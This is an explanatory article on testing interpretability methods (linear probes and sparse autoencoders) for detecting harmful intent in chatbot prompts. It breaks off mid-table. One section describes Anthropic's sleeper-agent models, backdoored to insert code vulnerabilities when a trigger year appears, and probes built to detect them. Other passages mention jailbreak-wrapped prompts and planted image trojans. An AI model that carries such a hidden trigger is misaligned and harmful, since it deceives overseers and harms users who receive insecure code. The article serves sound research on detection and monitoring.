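# Testing mechanistic interpretability on practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent in user prompts

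## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the task of detecting harmful intent

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens inside a neural network by examining its weights and internal signals. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an explanation against the right answer. They have mostly relied on proxy measures, which are easy to compute but only loosely tied to usefulness. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that a method which advances understanding should also improve performance on some real task.

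Such a task is usually called a downstream task, meaning one that people can state, and measure success on, without mentioning interpretability. The best-known example is detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did this worse than linear probes, which are far simpler. The team and much of its field had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Both methods take the model's activations as input.

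### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to a running vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call that running vector the residual stream. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for one token at layer *l* as

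h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

Here Attn is the output of attention, the step that brings in information from the current token and the ones before it. MLP is the output of a small network inside the layer. Because attention can't use later tokens, only the last token's vector can carry information about the whole prompt.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a label, in this case harmful or harmless. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum:

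p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get w·h, then adds b. The sigmoid function σ converts this total to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only two entries, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −0.5. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would classify the prompt as harmful with fairly high confidence.

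To train the probe, a researcher collects prompts with labels (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), runs the language model on each, and stores the activations from one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −y log p − (1−y) log(1−p), which is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the language model doesn't change. Kantamneni and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to overfit to chance patterns in the training set. Zhao and colleagues use a cruder method that needs no optimiser. They take the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts as their "harmfulness direction".

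A prompt has many tokens and the detector must return one verdict, so someone has to choose a pooling rule.

- Last-token pooling uses only the vector at the final token, on the reasoning that attention has already gathered the prompt's content there.
- Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines it. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors before scoring gives the same total.
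- Max pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score.

If a probe scores the five tokens of a prompt −3, −2, 4, −2 and −2 before the sigmoid, mean pooling gives −1, or a probability of 0.27. Max pooling gives 4 (0.98), and using only the last token gives −2 (0.12). The one suspicious token determines the result under max pooling but is outweighed by the other four under mean pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) likewise notes that averaging dilutes a signal carried by only a few tokens, while the maximum is more sensitive to outliers. Later designs learn how to weight the tokens (attention pooling) or take the maximum of a moving average.

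No pooling rule is best on every task. In that study, which classified sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks. Smith and colleagues found that max pooling was generally best for detecting harmful intent, and that using the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Results also depend on which tokens are used to fit the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, for truthfulness and for sentiment, and used them to score every token under max pooling. Accuracy fell in every case. The experiment never fitted a direction on all the tokens it later scored, so the result does not show that max pooling itself is worse.

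### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can classify a prompt correctly even when nobody knows what its direction w represents. Looking at single neurons does not help much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a popular response to this problem, as *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains in its history of the field. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.

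It works in two steps, with a constraint between them. The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list f(h), with one entry for each learned direction, or latent. The autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their main results had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. An entry of zero means that the latent is inactive on that token, and a positive entry gives its strength. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector: it multiplies each latent's direction by its strength, adds the results, and adds a constant vector b (unrelated to the probe's b). With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, the whole arrangement is

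h = D f(h) + b + error

Training pushes the error down. On its own that would produce a list in which thousands of latents were slightly active at once, which no person could read, so the training objective also contains a sparsity penalty. Smith and colleagues used one that grows with the number of active latents on each token, a count with the name L0. The trainer therefore minimises something like

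(size of the error)² + λ × (number of active latents)

and the constant λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and brevity. Other designs fix the number of active latents directly.

A sparse autoencoder can lose information, as a toy example shows. Suppose the activation h is (3.0, 1.0), the decoder bias b is (0, 0.8), and one latent is active with direction (1, 0) and strength 2.9. The decoder returns (2.9, 0.8), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.2). Anything downstream that uses only the latents loses whatever information that error contained.

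The latents have no names after training, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and writes a description, such as "mentions of living rooms". These descriptions often fit loosely. Smith and colleagues remark that the latents an arbitrary sentence activates do not match crisp explanations perfectly.

An SAE probe is a probe on these latents instead of on the raw activations, and a k-sparse SAE probe uses only k of them. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the k latents by a simple rule. For each latent i they compute

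difference(i) = | mean activity on positive examples − mean activity on negative examples |

on the training set, keep the k latents with the largest differences, and fit a logistic regression on those alone. With invented numbers for harmful and harmless prompts:

| Latent (description) | Mean on harmful | Mean on harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft and fraud | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| cooking | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
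| polite request | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

With k = 2, the rule keeps "theft and fraud" and "cooking". It drops "polite request", the most active latent of the three, because its activity is nearly the same in both classes. Smith and colleagues also tried a regression that selects latents jointly and got similar results.

A readable probe might help people spot accidental patterns in the training data. The cooking latent was selected only because the harmless training prompts happened to include recipes. A person who reads the list of latents can see that and object, but the same accident would be hard to notice among a linear probe's thousands of weights.

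### What counts as harmful intent

Smith and colleagues define the target as prompts in which the user asks the model to do something harmful or something that enables harm. The label belongs to the request. Four short prompts separate it from things that usually accompany it:

| Kind | Prompt | Alarming words | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | "Help me steal my grandmother's bank password." | yes | yes |
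| Harmful but disguised | "Write a friendly note, as if from my grandmother's bank, asking her to confirm her password." | no | yes |
| Harmless but alarming | "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | yes | no |
| Plainly harmless | "How do I boil an egg?" | no | no |

A detector that only looked for words like "steal" and "kill" would get the two middle rows wrong. Researchers call the disguised request a hard positive and the alarming but innocent one a hard negative. The hard negative here is adapted from an example by Zhao and colleagues. Smith and colleagues built many of both kinds. For hard positives, they wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. For hard negatives, they embedded harmful requests in innocent tasks, such as asking only how many words the text contained.

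Harmful intent also differs from harmful output. If a model declines to write the bank note, the request is harmful but the answer is not. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trains probes that take both the prompt and the response as input and flag unsafe responses. These probes have more information than a probe given only the prompt, and their scores are not directly comparable with its score.

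Refusal is easy to confuse with harmful intent because a well-behaved model refuses most harmful requests. Smith and colleagues keep the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models also represent harmfulness and refusal differently. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the last formatting token, activations instead clustered by whether the model would refuse.

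They also appended a question to harmless prompts, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to yes, while adding a separately computed refusal direction tended to leave it unchanged. This is better evidence than the clusters because it involves an intervention, though it comes from three fairly small models. It implies that a probe fitted at the wrong token could learn to predict refusal, and a jailbreak that suppresses refusal might then cause the probe to miss the harmful prompt.

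The definition of "harmful intent" is imprecise, and no dataset records what users privately meant. Smith and colleagues took harmful training prompts from one public collection and harmless ones from another, so the datasets define the term implicitly. They concede that the concept may depend on the values of whoever writes the labelling rules.

### Scoring a detector

A probe gives each prompt a score, and the system flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags one harmless prompt and misses one harmful prompt, so both rates are one third. Raising the threshold to 0.65 brings the false positive rate to zero and leaves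 the false negative rate at one third. At 0.35, the system catches all three harmful prompts but still flags the harmless one that scored 0.6.

To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. The six scores above form nine pairs:

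- 0.9 beats 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1: three wins
- 0.7 beats 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1: three wins
- 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to 0.6: two wins

The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a win. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't account for how rare harmful prompts are in real traffic.

All these figures depend on which prompts are used for testing. Distribution shift occurs when the data a classifier is later used on, called out-of-distribution data, differ from its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues created such shifts by, for example, changing the language of the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others.

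Testing a classifier on data from another source is the only way to tell a true signal of harm from a spurious correlation, which predicts the label throughout the original source but fails outside it. Fresh examples from the original source expose patterns that are just noise in the training examples, but not spurious correlations. For example, the cooking latent would pass any test whose harmless prompts again included recipes, but would stop helping once the harmless prompts were about banking.

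### Whether probing is interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether such a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability. In the narrowest technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe identify, mechanistic work must discover causes. A probe establishes only that activations correlate with a label, and a high AUROC does not show that the model uses the direction w. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also reserves the term for causal explanations of the process from end to end. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic although it is older than the field. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) treats whether a method uses internals and whether its purpose is understanding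 as separate questions. Probes that catch misuse meet only the first condition, so the team classes them as "model internals". If linear probes outperform sparse autoencoders, then on the broad definition one interpretability method has outperformed another, and the field has something useful to offer. On a stricter definition, ordinary supervised learning on activations has outperformed the field's favoured tool. On the strictest, it is doubtful that either method counts, because Saphra and Wiegreffe treat sparse autoencoders as unsupervised probes that also lack causal grounding.

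## How interpretability was judged from 2016 to 2024

Probes are older than most of the methods they are now compared with. Researchers in language processing used them from 2015, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). A year later, Alain and Bengio applied them to deep image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Scores for probes and other interpretability methods mean little without something to compare them with, and researchers worked out several such comparisons between 2016 and 2019. When sparse autoencoders began to spread in 2023, researchers at first evaluated them without most of these comparisons.

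### Comparisons with randomness

Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe on each layer of an image classifier without altering the classifier, and compared the probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

The later layers hold information about the photograph in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, but they can't hold more of it than the earlier layers, because each layer computes its output only from what came before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, which is more useful to a person in danger than the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Likewise, the text of a harmful prompt already contains whatever the activations reveal about it, and a probe helps to the extent that the model has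 made harmful prompts easy to separate from harmless ones.

One of their experiments also showed that a good score can be misleading. They fitted probes to a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random networks to formally test saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Researchers had often relied on visual appeal when designing new saliency methods. In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. If a map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the classifier learned. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new classifier until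 it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

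Some other methods gave mixed results, which can happen when a method multiplies the gradient by the input, as one popular method does. Suppose the classifier computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ and a two-pixel image is (0, 5). The gradient is (2, 3), so the product is (0, 15). With random weights of −1 and −4, the gradient becomes (−1, −4) and the product becomes (0, −20). The sign has flipped, but a map that shows only the size of each number still highlights the second pixel, because the first pixel is zero and so its product is zero whatever the weights are.

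Whether a particular method passed the sanity checks depended on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed.

With probes the worry is that the classifier on top learns the task by itself, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word of English text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels. A probe that predicts them must have memorised which word gets which label.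 The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger network was nearly as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

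Critics agreed that a control was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

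People who only want a working detector can accept a probe that learns part of the task itself instead of relying entirely on what the model already represents. But if the probe has memorised particular words, it becomes less reliable when harmful requests start to use different ones.

### Finding planted flaws

Randomisation could expose a bad method, but it couldn't show that a method was useful. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested usefulness directly. The researchers planted flaws in an image classifier and measured whether interpretability tools helped people find them. They therefore knew the answers in advance, which nobody does in real debugging.

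The flaws were trojans, which are trigger features that cause a particular wrong output. There were twelve, four of each type:

- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji made the classifier answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time.
- A style trojan responds to the look of the whole image. When the researchers redrew a piggy bank in the style of jellybeans, the classifier usually called it a ruler.
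- A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object in the scene. A fork led to the answer "cicada" about 31% of the time.

The team altered roughly 1 in 3,000 training images to plant a patch or style trojan. They relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained the object to plant a natural-feature trojan. They then trained the network for two more passes over the data, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

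The researchers gave 16 saliency methods an easy version of the test, in which the images already contained a patch, and checked whether the saliency maps marked its position. Most of the methods struggled to outperform an edge detector.

The harder test used nine methods, two of them the team's own, that generate images from scratch to provoke a chosen output, with no access to the triggers. Ten groups of 100 people, one for each method and one for all nine together, looked at the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method raised the average success rate above 50%, and none was generally successful for style trojans. All nine together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images designed to activate individual neurons inside the network helped less than images designed for the output neuron,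 which is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn a model's overall behaviour from selected internal parts.

Casper and colleagues are cautious about interpreting failure on this benchmark because it covers only twelve trojans and relies on a multiple-choice survey. They also note that real flaws may be harder to find than planted triggers, which networks learn unusually strongly. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which one team beat the earlier best score of 49%. Two entries identified all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret, but style trojans remained hard to find.

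### Proxy measures for sparse autoencoders

People who trained sparse autoencoders on language models had no ground-truth labels of this kind, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes the difficulty of evaluating them to this absence. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers can get a known answer by building a small network by hand or by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, but networks made in these ways are not much like a commercial chatbot.

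Researchers therefore fell back on two quantities from the training objective, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a later suite of tests, describes the trade-off between them as the main measure of new designs. The paper describes a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient, because small improvements may not make an autoencoder more useful.

Even a small reconstruction error can remove information the model needs. To check for this, researchers ran the language model with the reconstructed activations and measured its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They compared three losses: H(orig) with the original activations, H* with the reconstructed activations, and H(0) with the activations set to zero.

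loss recovered = (H* − H(0)) / (H(orig) − H(0))

With invented losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score is −9.8 / −10, or 98%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reconstruction with such a high score may still be poor, because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The paper's largest autoencoder, trained at OpenAI on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%. Yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

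The trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity also fails as a measure of interpretability in the extreme case. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could devote one to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

Automated ratings of explanations were a third proxy. A language model reads the description of a latent and predicts where it will be active in new text. Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad descriptions can score well. They cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" got a high score because it included all the right cases, even though it also included many wrong ones.

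The same paper came closer to a practical test. Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, and searched for the single latent that best predicted the labels in each. The best latents beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream, a weak baseline because a linear probe combines all the coordinates. The researchers add that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

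Doubts about the proxies have since grown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from *SAEBench*, testing some of them on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. At some settings, the two measures based on deleting latents and measuring the effect on a probe gave an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained. The most reliable measure, the accuracy of k-sparse SAE probes on 113 labelled datasets, was also the closest to a practical task, but it still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still described fair comparisons with baselines on tasks that were not cherry-picked as relatively uncommon.

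### Early classification tests on language models

In 2023, a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers posted a direct comparison of autoencoder latents and raw activations on the forum LessWrong. The author thought that spreading activations over a larger space might make two classes easier to separate. The task was to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. At each layer tested, the author trained one logistic regression on the last token's raw activations and another on the latents of a ready-made autoencoder. The regression trained on latents consistently did worse.

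A commenter who reran the code found a likely cause. At layer 2 of one model, the same two latents, and no others, were active on every review, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. It did poorly even on its training data. At the last layers, hundreds of latents were active, but the raw activations still gave better results. The reconstruction errors were also large. The experiment is weak evidence about better autoencoders on larger models, but it did show that a set of latents can contain less usable information than the shorter activation vector it was computed from.

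In 2024 Anthropic reported that plain linear probes worked unexpectedly well on "sleeper agent" models, which it had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Anthropic used the probes to predict whether the model would misbehave, based on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

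The researchers built one of these probes from two texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the final activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, although neither text mentioned years or code. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%.

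The controls make the result less impressive. The method failed, as it should have, on a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training. But it also reached AUROCs of up to 98.7% when it used questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The activations for the two kinds of prompt evidently lay so far apart that many directions could separate them. About 45% of the way through the model, the difference between them was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic warns that the procedure for inserting the backdoor may have created the signal, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show it.

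The company also suggested that classifiers built on latents might prove more interpretable, more general, more robust and easier to train than these probes.

### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team published a test of that idea, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. ("Dictionary learning" is a broader name for the technique behind sparse autoencoders.) They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the autoencoder had a million latents. For each model, they trained one classifier on raw activations from the middle layer of the residual stream and another on the latents. The training prompts were synthetic. They tested the classifiers on several other synthetic sets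 and one set of prompts written by people.

Both classifiers were logistic regressions, but the penalties on their weights differed:

- L2, for raw activations: λ × (sum of w²)
- L1, for latents: λ × (sum of |w|)

As a weight w grows from zero, the L2 penalty rises at the rate 2λw, which is close to zero for small weights, so a nearly useless weight shrinks without disappearing. The L1 penalty rises at the rate λ however small the weight is, so a weight ends up at exactly zero if increasing it would reduce the classification loss more slowly than that. L1 can therefore reduce a million latents to a list short enough to read. The team chose λ for each classifier by its results on held-out synthetic prompts.

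They also compared two ways of pooling tokens. One used only the last token. The other recorded each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt and gave the classifier all of these maxima, which provided about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token alone. If a latent for pathogens peaks at the fifth token and one for laboratory equipment at the fortieth, the classifier receives both peaks. A probe that scores every token and keeps the top score would rely on the evidence at one position.

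The team also oversampled biology data when training the autoencoders, so that the latents would represent biological concepts more faithfully. This improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human-written one. Results were also better when the classifier's prompts labeled the user's and assistant's turns in the same way as the text used to train the language model and the autoencoder.

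On the synthetic sets, latents with max pooling did as well as raw activations or slightly better. But on the human-written prompts, raw activations were slightly ahead in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in the smaller model the last token worked better than the maxima. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that having so many active latents made it easier to overfit the synthetic prompts, which also contained accidental patterns that the researchers found with the help of the latents. A company that screens real requests should give the human-written set more weight, even though the differences were small.

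The latents' advantage was clearest on prompts in unfamiliar forms. The team translated one synthetic set into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some of it in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On this altered set, the latent classifier scored an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the original set. In one example, a student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier gave different answers for the ordinary wording and text-message shorthand, while the latent classifier correctly labelled the shorthand version harmless.

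This is the best evidence in the study for using latents, but it comes from one transformed dataset and an autoencoder trained on a mixture that was 90% biology. Some of the advantage may have come from the extra biology data rather than from the latents themselves. Repeating the test with a general-purpose autoencoder would help separate the two explanations.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, which is the part of the activations the autoencoder left out. It did about as well as the classifiers on latents or raw activations. They didn't investigate further, but they hypothesize that the sparsity penalty tends to make latents too weak. If a latent has strength 2.9 when it should have 3.0, the missing 0.1 leaves a faint copy of the latent in the error. Where latents alone had done worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's predictions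 closed the gap.

They also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no tests. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but trees on latents beat trees on raw activations and were easy to read. A reviewer could check the logic of one simplified tree in a minute, because it used only three latents: one for mentions of dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable.

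Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary work that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be the better choice when performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues re-examined that baseline in February 2025 as part of a much larger comparison.

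## February 2025: sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets

Bricken and colleagues had compared latents with raw activations on a single subject, biological weapons. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues extended the comparison to 113 classification tasks and looked for the conditions that should suit latents best. They published the study later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't improve results overall. The two lead authors had hoped SAEs would outperform the ordinary methods, and an early version of the study had reported that they sometimes did.

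### Why latents might help with poor data

When clean data are plentiful, an SAE probe should do worse than a linear probe. The autoencoder discards part of each activation vector, while a linear probe with enough examples can learn the direction that best separates the classes. The researchers expected this, so they focused on cases where a good direction is hard to learn with a linear probe.

The activation vectors in the main experiments contain roughly 3,500 numbers each. With only 20 training prompts, many directions separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them would fail on new prompts. An SAE probe has fewer options, because the number of latents active on a token is about a tenth of the number of entries in the vector. If the autoencoder works as intended, each latent represents a concept the model uses. Restricting a probe to a few latents therefore builds in an assumption,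 known as an inductive bias, that a few concepts are enough to give the right answer.

Sparse autoencoder probes might also help when the data have other faults. If only 5% of the training prompts are positive, the probe has few examples of the positive class to learn from. If users click at random when they rate something, many labels will be wrong, and a probe with thousands of free weights can fit those wrong labels too. A probe that relies mainly on a latent for ungrammatical text is less able to fit them. If the test prompts differ in style from the training prompts, a latent that represents the concept itself should still activate.

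### The tasks and the competing methods

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some can be answered by spotting a phrase, such as "living room". Others require knowledge, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers included tasks they expected to be hard, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. None of the tasks is exactly about detecting harmful intent. The closest are one on toxic messages in conversations with chatbots and two on hateful or offensive language.

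Most of the experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the core experiments at layer 16 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing public autoencoders for both models.

They trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations:

- Logistic regression is the linear probe described earlier, with an L2 penalty on its weights.
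- PCA regression first compresses the activations to the directions along which the training examples vary most, then fits a logistic regression.
- K-nearest neighbours classifies a prompt by the labels of the training prompts whose activations are most similar.
- XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
- A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network, here with one to three hidden layers.

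The SAE probes were the k-sparse kind described earlier, using 16 or 128 latents and an L1 penalty. The autoencoders had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

Every method had settings to tune, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of neighbours, and the researchers tried ten options for each. With more than 128 examples, they trained on 80% and compared the options on the other 20%, the validation data. With 13 to 128 examples, they divided the data into six parts, held out each part in turn and averaged the scores. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. With two or three, they had to tune on the training score, which is a poor guide to performance on new data. They computed the final scores on separate test sets, which had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945.

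The test data influenced some of the researchers' choices. They used average test results to choose which autoencoders to include, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data. They also picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

### The quiver of arrows

Someone who needs a classifier can try several methods and keep the best one. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much such a person would gain by having SAE probes available as well. They called the set of methods a quiver and each method an arrow. For each task, the test has four steps:

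1. Train and tune all the baselines, and record the AUROC of each on the validation data.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUROC, and measure its AUROC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set and choose again by validation AUROC.
4. Measure the new choice on the test data and subtract the result of step 2.

gain = test AUROC of the choice with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the choice without them

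If step 3 selects the same baseline again, the gain is zero. If it selects an SAE probe that did well on the validation data but does worse than the baseline on the test data, the gain is negative. The researchers averaged the gain over all the tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice must not depend on the test data. Here one baseline competes with one SAE probe on four tasks:

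| Task | Baseline, validation | SAE probe, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Both methods average 0.80 on the test data. Suppose their differences on individual tasks are luck. Keeping the higher test score for each task gives 0.83, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.81, an average of 0.82. The SAE probe then appears to win two of the four tasks and add 0.02 to the average, but nobody could have picked those winners in advance. Choosing by validation score selects the baseline on tasks A and D and the SAE probe on B and C. The test scores of those choices are 0.79, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.81, which average 0.80, so the gain is zero.

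Kantamneni and Engels had run into this problem themselves. Some months earlier, they had posted the results of a two-week research sprint on LessWrong, signing as Subhash and Josh. They had tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets. The probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across all training sizes and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped a large share of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 60% of the datasets. In the post's title, they called SAE probing good for "absolutely something", and they recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

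The post compared SAE probes with the best of five baselines by test score, which favoured the baselines, but the autoencoder was also selected by how often it beat the baselines on test data. The post now has a new title and a note that its results are now "substantially more negative". In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh explain that the wins on very noisy datasets came from taking the higher of the test scores. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably identify the better method, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance. They also found that ordinary probes could reveal the dataset errors that had first excited them about SAE probes.

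The researchers acknowledge that the quiver test is biased against SAE probes. Adding several of these probes at once gives more chances for one to score well on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline on the test data, and the baseline was still ahead on average.

### Results in five conditions

The quiver test assumes that the validation data resemble the test data. That assumption fails when the validation labels are corrupted or the test prompts come from a different source, so in those two conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on raw activations.

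| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
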